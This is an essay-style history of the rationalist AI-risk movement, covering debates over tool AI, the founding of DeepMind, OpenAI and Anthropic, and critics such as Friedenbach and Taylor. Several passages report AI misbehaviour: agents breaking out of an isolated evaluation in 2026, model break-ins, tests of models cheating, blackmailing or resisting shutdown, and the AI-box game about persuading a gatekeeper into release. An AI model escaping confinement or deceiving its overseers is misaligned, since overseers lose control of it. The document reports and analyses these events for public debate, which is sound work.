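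In June 2012 Yudkowsky argued in a separate post on tool AI that a tool could go wrong in nearly as many ways as an agent, so designing either would take the same experts. He did not completely deny that a tool would be safer. But he wrote in the discussion that calling a program a tool did not make its mathematics safe, and that most powerful programs would be deadly if somebody got the mathematics wrong.

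Readers argued that a driver can see whether a route makes sense, but people using a tool far more intelligent than themselves would follow its plans without understanding them. A system administrator said that when he wrote a program, he first had it answer a question, and once it did so reliably, he let it act on the answers with as little human input as possible. A tool could become an agent this way because approving everything by hand was tedious, even if nobody wanted power.

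In his full reply in July, Muehlhauser added that if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. He denied that the case for worrying needed a sudden jump, arguing that machines would eventually do most tasks and would not necessarily do what people like. He conceded that he and his colleagues had often overestimated their own rationality. Karnofsky was not persuaded. He thought it fair to compare the institute with all charities that ask for money, while Muehlhauser compared it with the few that worked on the same problem.

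In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a LessWrong thread, one reader argued that a failed attempt at a friendly AI could be worse than extinction. A machine indifferent to people would kill them, but one with almost correct human values might keep them alive and miserable. When the talk turned to deals between distant superintelligences, the theme of Roko's basilisk, Yudkowsky said he wished everyone except a few specialists would shut up about it. Another member replied that he could not trust a group that wanted to build a superintelligence and discouraged discussion of how it would make decisions.

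Events have partly supported both sides of the argument over tool AI. Question-answering chatbots came first and proved very useful without acting by themselves, as Karnofsky expected. But nobody can read a list of options and scores from inside a neural network, as he imagined they could, and companies soon gave the chatbots the power to act. His first objection has become the accepted view at MIRI, which no longer hopes to build a friendly superintelligence.

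### Where the critics ended up

In 2012, Karnofsky assumed that an important topic must have experts, and that if they ignored the institute they probably had good reasons. He guessed that the tool idea was one of those reasons. He described how he gave up this view in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, a long 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell's work on less proven causes.

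In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met people who worked in AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks, or afraid of looking unserious, and did not seem to have specific arguments against them. He thought Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made much the same case as MIRI, but more carefully, and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it when it came out in 2014. Instead it received a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a real problem. None of the critics used the tool argument. Reports from a conference in Puerto Rico early in 2015 convinced Karnofsky that AI researchers had no hidden counterarguments.

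He had also learned that in reinforcement learning an agent might be easier to build than a tool, and that deep learning made it very hard to see how a program reached its results. MIRI had become better run as well.

An example shows how much the silence of experts could matter. Suppose a reader is undecided about the argument, at 50%, and thinks that experts who had studied it would stay silent 10% of the time if it were sound and 80% of the time if it were not. Their silence lowers her estimate to 11%. If she then learns that they never studied it, their silence is almost no evidence either way, and her estimate returns to about 50%. Karnofsky needed something more to become an advocate. He had Russell's agreement, and he found the published criticisms weak, but in 2011 he had not felt qualified to judge such criticisms himself.

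His opinion of the people changed too. In January 2014 he had a long talk with MIRI's leaders, published as *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014). He opened it by saying he cared about global catastrophes in general and saw no sharp line between those and extinction. The talk helped persuade him that MIRI's staff did not rely on infinitesimal chances. They thought the key scenarios had a probability of at least 1%, and sometimes at least 10%.

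By 2016 Karnofsky regarded effective altruists as the closest thing he had to a peer group. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he was not certain he had been right to change his mind and still sympathised with people who held his former views.

In February 2014 Sinick added a note to one of his 2010 posts, saying that MIRI had evolved substantially and his criticisms no longer applied to it. In late 2014 Kruel wrote that he wanted to end the quarrel, which was harming his health, and offered to put statements endorsed by MIRI at the top of any of his critical posts. He did not say that MIRI had answered his criticisms. Goertzel went on trying to build AGI. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard praised one of the institute's papers but still called it too pessimistic about machines learning human values.

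### Argument and company

The institute was open to criticism in 2012, and its director conceded embarrassing facts in public. Karnofsky, for his part, set out beforehand what would change his mind. But the criticisms the institute accepted were mostly about management, and neither side changed the other's views on AI much that year. Karnofsky's views shifted later, in response to outsiders' reactions to Bostrom's book and the progress of deep learning.

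The circle was also small. Kruel, Sinick, Nick Beckstead and Dario Amodei all reviewed Karnofsky's 2012 draft. Beckstead later worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. By 2016 Beckstead was Karnofsky's housemate and colleague, and led Open Philanthropy's grants to effective altruist groups. Karnofsky himself brought up his social circle, but called it a relatively minor factor because he had little social contact with other members.

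He may be right, but people are poor judges of how much their friends influence them. In his early years he suspected that he liked the community's arguments too much because they were put in language he found natural, and he tried to become more like people with solid achievements. He later decided that such people were too busy to think about these questions, and that nobody had clearly thought more about the risks of AI than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. That may have been true, but it also meant that the people best placed to check the argument already believed it.

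His grants suggest that he did not simply join his friends. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, less than it had considered giving. After consulting outside reviewers, it said it had strong reservations about MIRI's technical research, but it wanted to support the group partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the problem so early. In 2017 it granted $3.75 million over three years, after a respected machine-learning researcher praised one of MIRI's papers. Most of its advisers' views still left it sceptical, but it now thought the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It granted more than $2 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. In 2012 Karnofsky had refused to accept a small chance of an enormous benefit as a reason to fund the institute. The later grants relied on a similar argument with a larger chance, though nobody could measure either chance.

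## Influence on AI companies, funders and politics

When Karnofsky advised donors to avoid the Singularity Institute in 2012, its people had already helped start an AI company that would soon matter more than any of the institute's papers. Habryka (2024), in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, claimed that LessWrong's ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. He runs LessWrong and was asking readers for $3 million, so he had a reason to overstate the influence. Some of the links he lists are well documented, but others depend on what people at a party later told a reporter.

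### DeepMind's first money

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began giving to the institute in the mid-2000s. His foundation gave about $1.6 million, according to MIRI's list of its largest donors. In August 2010 two researchers based in London, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, spoke at the institute's Singularity Summit in San Francisco. The journalist Cade Metz reported in the New York Times in 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at Thiel's townhouse in 2010, and that they founded DeepMind that autumn with an investment from Thiel's firm. In his book *Genius Makers* (2021), Metz writes that £1.4 million of the first £2 million came from Thiel.

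The talks and the investment are on record, while the introduction is only reported, though nobody involved seems to dispute it. The movement's influence on the founders' plans is harder to establish. Habryka writes that Legg posted on LessWrong early on and credits Yudkowsky for his decision to work on AGI. But Legg had also worked for Ben Goertzel's AI company around 2000, long before the forum existed, and has said that a book by Kurzweil convinced him AGI was coming. When Alexander Kruel, one of the institute's critics, sent questions to AI researchers in 2011, Legg, who was then running a company trying to build AGI, replied that AI was his number one risk for the century.

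Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had supported the institute, also invested in DeepMind and sat on its board. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. He hoped a worried investor could push such companies towards caution. In 2023 he told the news site Semafor that this approach had failed.

Thiel funded Yudkowsky's institute when it aimed to build a superintelligence, but he now objects to Yudkowsky, who wants to prevent one. In October 2025 the Washington Post reported on recordings of private lectures in which Thiel described a modern Antichrist as somebody who wants to stop science, and named Yudkowsky as an example.

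### OpenAI and Anthropic

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. That summer Elon Musk read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which drew heavily on Yudkowsky's ideas, and warned on Twitter that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI.

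Three months later Altman emailed Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They announced OpenAI that December. The email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, is the best evidence for the movement's part in founding the company, because Altman wrote it in private and before he had anything to defend. It also shows that he accepted Yudkowsky's warning but departed from him by deciding to build AI himself.

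Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" by replacing the beginnings of cooperation with a contest over who would own the technology.

Other people from the same circle supported OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. According to the grant page, he shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In 2021 the Amodeis and several colleagues left to found Anthropic, saying that developers needed to pay more attention to safety. After Tallinn's funding round, the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist, invested about $500 million in the company in 2022. Karnofsky joined Anthropic's staff in 2025.

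Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has said that a 2018 explanation of Christiano's research, posted on LessWrong by another member, was a major reason he later took up that research. This is stronger evidence of the forum's influence than most, because he names the text and what he did after reading it, but it concerns a researcher's choice of problem rather than the founding of a company. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she doesn't identify with the term effective altruism.

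Yudkowsky's ideas took hold among these people even though Kurzweil was much better known. Zack Davis, a long-time member, offered an explanation in emails to Metz in August 2025, when Metz was writing a book that treats this "internet ideology" as a driving force behind DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Davis thinks Kurzweil's visions of immortality and nanotechnology sounded like religion, whereas Yudkowsky taught a way of reasoning that engineers found credible, and they accepted his forecast along with it. Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, told Metz that October that Kurzweil's implausible predictions had come true. In his view, Yudkowsky's fame had grown much faster than his record of correct predictions because the market rewards warnings of doom.

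Davis's explanation fits the researchers better than the investors, because Musk and Altman cite Bostrom's book and the danger it describes but have said little about Bayes' rule.

### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Two of the four directors who voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, and many commentators agreed that believers in AI doom had tried to stop a successful company.

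Reuters supported this account when it reported that researchers had written to the board about a discovery, known as Q*, that they thought might threaten humanity. A source then told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter. Q* did exist, and Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI at the time, remembers giving it a tricky crossword puzzle and marvelling as it reasoned through the answers.

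The directors gave a different account. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and another of the four, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Emmett Shear, who was interim chief executive for three days and is a fan of the rationalists, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate also attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, though it reported to a board that had already taken Altman back.

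This evidence favours a quarrel over honesty as the immediate cause, but the ideas also played a part. OpenAI's founders had given a nonprofit board power over the company because they feared what AI could do, and people who worried about catastrophe held seats on it for that reason. The New York Times reported that Toner told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission, which a director of an ordinary company would be unlikely to say. Sutskever also testified that the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic while Altman was out.

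### The FTX claim

Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. His foundation's Future Fund had given about $4 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, mostly for LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and an office in Berkeley. Lightcone had spent nearly all of it before the collapse.

American bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company recover money it gave away while insolvent, even if the recipients did nothing wrong. By Lightcone's account, it offered the FTX estate a large part of its assets, and the estate refused without a counter-offer. On 13 May 2024 the estate sued in Delaware. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists four defendants: CFAR, which handled Lightcone's grants, two Lightcone companies and FTX's own foundation. According to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’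 conference venue*, the estate wanted $5 million back and alleged that the money had helped buy the Berkeley inn that became Lighthaven. Habryka says that FTX never paid directly for Lighthaven, although it encouraged him to expand aggressively.

Lightcone settled for $1.7 million, so no court decided who was right. The settlement was around half of what Lightcone had received, and legal fees took another 15%. Tallinn and the charity behind his Survival and Flourishing Fund advanced the settlement money. In return, the fund will halve any grant it would otherwise make to Lightcone until it has withheld $1.29 million.

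The settlement left Lightcone dependent on Tallinn. FTX had collapsed, and Open Philanthropy could no longer fund Lightcone because its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had withdrawn from this kind of work. About half of the people who advise Tallinn's fund on grants had to stand aside because they were friends of Lightcone's staff. Tallinn also held the mortgage on the campus. Lightcone cut its spending from $8 million a year to $3 million and asked its readers for donations, and one gave $150,000. Tallinn was one of Anthropic's first investors, so a forum that hosts criticism of AI companies owes much of its survival to an investor in one of them.

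### Did the warnings speed up the race?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when almost nobody would discuss the subject, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing an opponent, but his email to Musk eight years earlier supports the claim about OpenAI.

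Members of the movement also influenced AI companies through technical research. Christiano and others developed a way to train a model from people's judgements of its answers, as a step towards alignment, and OpenAI used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Assessing his own research in 2023, Christiano wrote that he thought it had sped up the arrival of powerful AI only a little and had been worth doing, and he gave detailed reasons.

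Yudkowsky blames Musk for OpenAI and has never believed that anyone should respond to the danger by joining the race. But his own institute planned to build superintelligent AI first, so OpenAI's founders had a precedent. Habryka concedes more. While asking for donations to his organisation, he said that the wider community has probably done harm comparable in size to the good, and that he can't tell which is larger.

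The main objection is that other people would have built such systems anyway. Google started a deep learning group in 2011 without help from the rationalists. Sutskever and two colleagues at the University of Toronto showed in 2012 how well large neural networks could recognise images. Eight Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Chips were getting cheaper throughout.

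This shows that somebody would have built language models, but the charge is about when they were built. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, and Huawei had a comparable model in Chinese ten months later, by April 2021. Huawei knew from OpenAI's paper that the method worked, and would probably have taken longer without that example. ChatGPT had a similar effect on Google, which already had a chatbot but hurried to release one only after ChatGPT became popular.

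If OpenAI brought today's AI forward by two years, and there was an even chance that Altman and Musk would have founded a similar company without reading about superintelligence, the movement's expected contribution was roughly one year. If the chance was 90%, it was about ten weeks. Both the two years and the probability are guesses, but a critic who thinks the movement sped AI up by a decade has to explain why Google would have done nothing for so long.

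Some evidence could narrow the guesses about how much the rationalists sped up AI. Google's internal plans from before ChatGPT would show when it meant to release a chatbot. DeepMind's early correspondence would show whether other investors were ready to pay if Thiel refused. Altman and Musk could testify about whether they would have started a laboratory without Bostrom's warning. A change in the growth of computing power when the companies appeared would also help, but Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to five-fold a year since 2010, with no obvious jump after OpenAI's founding. Growth might still have slowed without OpenAI, and there is no way to test that. The benefit of the rationalists' influence is just as uncertain, though many people now working on alignment would not otherwise have heard of it.

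### Governments and Jacob Coxon

The ideas reached governments too. Matt Clifford, who helped to organise Britain's AI summit in 2023, said that when he visited China, the risks people wanted to discuss were extremely similar to those in a LessWrong post. He said he didn't know enough of the history to judge how much one had caused the other, but Habryka quotes the remark as a promising sign of the forum's influence. In 2025 Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, whose website Lightcone built.

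Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had a much larger effect. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and wrote on X that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he left a week after switching from training models to making them safer, and two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest.

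Hubinger publicly agreed with him. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also admitted Anthropic has no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, unless governments regulate it better or the companies agree to slow down. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70% on the same condition.

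Reporters soon found that Coxon had a rationalist past. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes how he read Bostrom's book at school in Oxford, studied mathematics at Cambridge and then became involved with rationalists in London who hoped to remake British government. He lived at Newspeak House, a residence and venue for people interested in technology and politics. One guest at its rooftop parties was Logan Graham, then an adviser to Boris Johnson and now in charge of testing Anthropic's models for threats to national security. Coxon says he relates to the rationalists but opposes some practices associated with them, such as polyamory and veganism.

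Supporters of faster development called Coxon's resignation part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided alone and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Those people did spread his message quickly, and some of their organisations have funders connected to effective altruism. This is evidence that a network was ready to help him, but not that it told him to resign. He had previously resisted a friend who tried to talk him out of working on pretraining because it might be dangerous. He assumed that governments would slow development if they ever needed to.

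His career is also a small example of the acceleration charge. A book about the dangers of superintelligence helped form his worldview, and he then spent three years making models more capable because he thought AI was the most exciting opportunity on the planet.

Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step. Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Musk posted "Dario is right". President Trump answered that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail the country needed, and China accused the American executives of fearmongering.

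Coxon was only partly responsible for this reaction. Anthropic disclosed another break-in by its models in the same week, and the public had already heard about the attack on Hugging Face in July. Holly Elmore, whose group PauseAI US campaigns for a halt to AI development, took volunteers to meet members of Congress about four days after his thread and found that offices were suddenly asking for details. She compared the change to water finally boiling after heating for a long time. Elmore has a stake in the issue, but her account fits the order of events.

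### Doubts about the messengers

Coxon's background made Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, more sceptical of the alarm. Marshall writes about American politics and says he is not qualified to judge AI. But he noticed how many of the people predicting disaster were effective altruists, rationalists or longtermists (people who give great weight to the distant future). He called the popular versions of these movements "a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas" and said their prominence gave him a lot of pause. He also cautioned that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine", using ERL as an abbreviation for the three movements.

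In a later post on Talking Points Memo, he observed that many of the same people are both working at the companies building AI and sounding the alarm about it. He found it bizarre that an industry would call its product essential and inevitable while saying it might exterminate everyone within two or three years.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, argued in the New York Times that AI leaders' apocalyptic talk doesn't mean they have seen evidence that others haven't, since rationalists have always talked that way. In *Will AI Kill You?*, the journalist Jesse Singal called this kind of reasoning "the weirdo argument". He replied that odd people can be right, and that the calmer authorities Newport cites have interests of their own. One of them, Jensen Huang, runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips. Singal discloses that he donates to effective altruist causes and knows some of the people involved.

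Singal is right that a person's lifestyle has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but this doesn't answer Newport's point about evidence. If 60 of a laboratory's 100 safety researchers were already alarmed when they applied for the job and 70 are alarmed now, the informative figure is the ten of the other 40 who changed their minds. Hubinger was writing about AI risk on LessWrong before he joined Anthropic, so his 10% is weaker evidence for an outsider than the same figure from somebody who arrived unworried. Coxon falls in between, since he had read Bostrom as a schoolboy but was in no hurry to act until he saw the models improve faster than he expected.

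Elmore accepts the danger but objects to Yudkowsky. On the podcast *Doom Debates* that autumn, she told its host, Liron Shapira, that Yudkowsky had wanted a small team at MIRI to build an AI and use it for a "pivotal act", his term for a single step that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His best-known example is destroying the world's most powerful computer chips, though he did not offer it as an actual plan. Elmore called the plan for MIRI a coup. She said Yudkowsky had never asked himself, even as alignment came to look harder and harder, whether it was acceptable to try to "usurp the entire world".

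Shapira, who volunteers for her organisation, answered that Yudkowsky's goal already included people's consent, because the machine would do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. He also thought Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as the project advanced. Elmore asked when he would have done so, and said there was a lot of evidence that he would not have.

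Yudkowsky's early record supports her. His 1999 plan included evading regulation, and in 2013 he still wanted the institute to build a friendly AI itself. Shapira's first answer doesn't address who would decide to switch on a machine that works out what people would want. Under the plan, that would have been MIRI. His second answer is a guess, because the project never got that far.

Elmore wants a pause in AI development first, so that the public can deliberate about what happens next. Yudkowsky now asks governments to stop AI development by law and treaty. Elmore complains that he changed plans when the old one stopped looking feasible and has not said that the old one was wrong.

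## Why some members left

Holly Elmore rejected Yudkowsky's old plan but still campaigns about the danger he described. Other people left the community, or MIRI, the institute at its centre, and some published their reasons. Several rejected the way the community reasons, a former MIRI researcher rejected its predicted dates, and others still expected trouble from AI but objected to the people in the community.

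### Friedenbach and the thought experiments

In 2015 Mark Friedenbach was running a twice-monthly reading group on LessWrong for *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, the book version of the Sequences. He wanted each post to include contrasting views, so he listened to talks by other thinkers. Some were philosophers and futurists, such as Bostrom and Kurzweil. Others worked on scientific and engineering problems, such as Aubrey de Grey, who wants to cure ageing. To his surprise, Friedenbach decided that the philosophical speakers made the largest and most damaging mistakes. In *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* (2015), he gave up the group and told the forum to expect no more posts from him.

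Friedenbach's main criticism was that the rationalists reasoned by analogy when they should have built a model and tested it. His example was their argument that humans will be as helpless at predicting a superintelligence as a chimpanzee is at predicting a human. Friedenbach called this nonsense. People can work out what a mathematical model implies even when they cannot picture it, as string theorists do with eleven-dimensional space. He thought this ability was fully general, so people could reason in advance about how a superintelligence would behave, even without an intuitive feel for it.

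One reader replied in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* that people worry about the size of the gap between humans and a superintelligence, and that hardly anyone thinks a superintelligence would be literally impossible to understand. He compared it to a computer-generated proof ten million pages long that people would have to take on trust. Somebody else pointed out that they would only have to trust the program that checks the proof, which can be small and simple. So people can safely use work they cannot follow if there is a short way to check it, as there is for a mathematical proof but not for a plan for running an economy.

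Friedenbach granted that the essays in the Sequences on using words carefully and changing one's mind stood on their own. But he said the essays on quantum physics and AI drew definite conclusions from thought experiments alone. He had once thought these were isolated, fixable errors, but had come to think the essays taught readers to reason this way. He called them a "memetic hazard", meaning ideas that harm the people who pick them up.

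He did not want to ban thought experiments. Einstein used them to show that the physics of his day was confused, but in Friedenbach's view only observation showed that Einstein was right. He gave readers a procedure for when a clever argument makes an unlikely claim seem true:

1. Check whether your existing beliefs contradict one another.
2. Check whether you have overlooked data that already exist.
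3. If neither explains it, look for an experiment.
4. If no experiment is possible yet, act as if you don't know which theory is true.

His model for dealing with a risk that nobody can measure was the work on asteroids. Astronomers did not know how many asteroids crossed the Earth's orbit or what they were made of, so they built telescopes, sent probes and collected meteorites. Engineers fired projectiles at high speed to learn what an impact would do. He wanted researchers to treat AI the same way, by finding out how AI agents represent the world and their goals, and by testing which methods can confine an AI. He thought the Future of Life Institute, which paid for practical research, was doing this and MIRI was not.

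He also thought the fear did harm. He said that 100,000 people die every day of preventable causes, and he believed that AGI applied to medicine and nanotechnology could end much of this suffering within a generation. He complained that LessWrong had created "a band of Luddites" who considered themselves humanitarians.

That argument is open to Friedenbach's own objection. At 100,000 deaths a day, 36.5 million of the world's eight billion people die each year. Even if AI could save them all as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would save more lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. Friedenbach could reply that nobody knows whether a delay would do that, but he counted those deaths against LessWrong when nobody knew how soon AI would cure anything.

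He had a stake in the question because he was working on AI and nanotechnology projects in his spare time. He also kept most of his transhumanist views. He donated only to de Grey's foundation and was signing up to have his body frozen after death in the hope that future doctors could revive him.

### What the readers answered

John Maxwell, another member, wrote the reply that others in the thread praised. He said he would love to run a trial comparing universes that have a MIRI with universes that don't, but nobody knows how to. He argued that theory has to lead when experiments are impossible, and that people who insist on experiments may end up studying whatever is easy to test, like the man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see better there. Maxwell also pointed out that Friedenbach was himself reasoning by analogy, from asteroids to AI.

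The point about asteroids is fair, because astronomers could study real ones, whereas in 2015 nobody had anything like the AI that MIRI worried about.

Valentine, a member who wrote at length about how people fail to act on what they know, made the subtler objection that choosing a hypothesis to test already means raising its probability, because there are vastly more hypotheses than anyone can test. Another reader gave a numerical example. Suppose the odds against an idea start at 9,999,999 to 1, and thinking about it brings them down to 99 to 1, a change by a factor of about 100,000. If an experiment then takes the odds to 99 to 1 in favour, they change by a factor of about 10,000, so the thinking changed the odds more than the experiment did.

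Friedenbach answered that comparing ideas can expose an inconsistency in what a person believes but gives her no new evidence. A reader then asked him whether 3,339,799 is a prime number. Somebody who has never thought about it might put the chance at 50%. If she then learns that only about one in fifteen numbers of this size is prime, her estimate should fall to about 7%, although she has observed nothing new about the number itself. Friedenbach replied that mathematics is a special case, and that for questions about the real world people need evidence from outside their heads.

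Both men have a point, and they disagreed less than they seemed to. Valentine conceded that clever arguments usually shift people's beliefs in ways that break the laws of probability, and that experiments are much less likely to do so. He thought people in the community, himself included, gave such arguments too much weight. The two men disagreed about what to do while no experiment is available.

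Friedenbach's own plans for his death count against him here. He preferred freezing to a method that preserves the brain's structure but destroys the brain. Nobody knows whether a person is the information in a brain or the continuing process that runs in it. If it is the information, either method might work, but if it is the process, only freezing might. He had no experimental evidence about which theory was true, so he chose the method that could work under both. Someone who can't tell whether a superintelligence would be friendly can use the same reasoning to argue against building one yet.

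Commenters in the thread also discussed Yudkowsky's AI-box game, in which one player pretends to be an AI locked inside a computer and tries to persuade the other player, the gatekeeper, to release it. Some gatekeepers have agreed to. A defender called the game an existence proof, arguing that if a human can sometimes talk his way out, nobody can assume that a superintelligence couldn't. Friedenbach thought it tested nothing relevant, because the rules favoured the AI. Another critic added that the gatekeeper has to keep talking and that the players keep the transcripts secret, so outsiders can't look for other flaws. The game supports the defender's narrow claim, but it doesn't show how likely a real AI would be to escape.

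### How each side has fared since 2015

Friedenbach's views on method have held up better than his predictions. One of his sympathisers wrote in 2015 that future AI would almost certainly consist of huge neural networks, so most of MIRI's research, which assumed transparent systems built on mathematics and logic, would not apply to it. The leading systems turned out to be neural networks. Researchers can now run many of the experiments Friedenbach wanted, such as examining the insides of networks, testing whether models will cheat or blackmail people, and watching what agents do when they are supposed to stay inside a test. NASA also took the next step with asteroids in 2022, when it changed the orbit of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it.

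He was wrong about which skills AI would learn first. He expected that a general AI might speed up nanotechnology and medical research while being "utterly befuddled by social conventions", since nobody had programmed it to understand people. Language models learned to hold a conversation first, because they learned from human writing. That removes one reason for expecting a powerful AI to be bad at deceiving people.

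In the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an evaluation that was supposed to isolate them, so Friedenbach's opponents were right to take AI confinement seriously. But the agents found technical weaknesses, while the AI-box game is about a machine that persuades a person to release it. Engineers learned more about confinement from the incidents than they could have from the game, as Friedenbach would have expected.

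He was also wrong about the fear's immediate effect. When he wrote that it was turning people against AI research, readers asked whether anybody had given up such work after reading Bostrom or Yudkowsky. One said that worry about AI was the only reason he had applied for a grant to do practical work on it. Over the following years, the warnings helped persuade Altman to start OpenAI and drew Jacob Coxon towards the industry. The movement's best-known writers demanded a halt only later, and AI companies first paused some of their work over safety in 2026.

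Maxwell's case for theory has held up in part. Researchers test models for deception and resistance to being switched off partly because people had argued for years that such behaviour was likely. But the results have not settled the disagreement, because an experiment on today's agents cannot directly show what a much stronger system would do, which was the question MIRI cared about most.

### Taylor and the incentive to predict AGI soon

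Jessica Taylor rejected the belief that AGI would arrive soon. In a later account, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she explains that she chose MIRI over Google, despite the lower pay, because alignment seemed important and she liked working among people who organised their lives around the Sequences, many of whose ideas she had reached by herself. The account also describes conditions at MIRI that distressed her, but her 2019 essay, "The AI Timelines Scam", written after she left, is about forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

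Jessica Taylor's essay "The AI Timelines Scam" starts with an organisation that says AGI will probably come within twenty years but keeps many of its reasons secret, because they would help other people build it sooner. A colleague told Taylor that this was a very good lie, since nobody could disprove it. She argued that short timelines bring in money and attention, so people produce more of them than the evidence justifies. Researchers can get funding by promising results soon, and governments spend more if they fear that a rival is ahead, as the Americans did when Japan announced a large AI project in 1982 that later failed. Taylor also argued that people in the field discourage public criticism. She looked at how AI researchers on Twitter had treated Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, and inferred that they wanted to keep such disputes among themselves.

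Scott Alexander objected to the word "scam". He thought Taylor used it for honest people whose reasoning was unconsciously biased, and that she would be offended if he called her a liar by the same standard. She replied that she did not know how aware the fraudster Bernie Madoff was that he was lying, but he had certainly run a pyramid scheme. Her point was that a system can mislead people without anyone in it meaning to. This is reasonable, but "scam" suggests intent to most readers, and she could have made the same argument without it.

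Alexander also said that most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for nonprofits. Someone answered that nonprofits and universities have even more reason to exaggerate, because their advice is more valuable when a technology brings great opportunities and risks. Others thought the pressure favoured long timelines. One reader listed prominent AI researchers who had called AGI distant, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, and said that the profession associated short timelines with hype. Older researchers remembered earlier booms, when promises failed and funding dried up. Alexander thought Taylor could have written an equally convincing essay to show a bias towards long timelines.

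The argument about secrecy was more evenly balanced. A scientist who thought in 1940 that an atomic bomb was feasible had good reason not to explain why in public. But a forecaster with secrets can still publish the probability she gives to each date and roughly how much of it rests on reasons she can't share, so readers know how far they have to trust her. Another defence was that people may sensibly act as though AGI is near without believing that it is. If it comes early, few people will have had time to work on safety, so each extra person's work does more good. Taylor's side answered that people should settle the probabilities before deciding which possibilities to prepare for.

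Bayes' rule shows how much her argument can prove. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI within twenty years, and then the head of an AI company says he expects it. If he would say so 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the reader's estimate should rise to 39%. If his incentives are so strong that he would say it 90% of the time either way, the estimate should stay at 30%. It should not fall in either case, so a bias towards short timelines is a reason to ignore what interested people say, but it is not evidence for long timelines.

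Taylor doubted the technical arguments for AGI coming soon. She said that if she had found merit in them, she would have written a very different essay, or none. In the discussion she asked why anyone still expected AGI soon if everybody already knew that deep learning couldn't reason. This part of her case looks much weaker now, because six years later language models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. At about that time, one commenter returned to the thread and admitted to having badly underestimated AI's practical effects. The commenter thought the people promoting AI had been right in 2019 that the public underrated it, whatever their motives and however bad their arguments.

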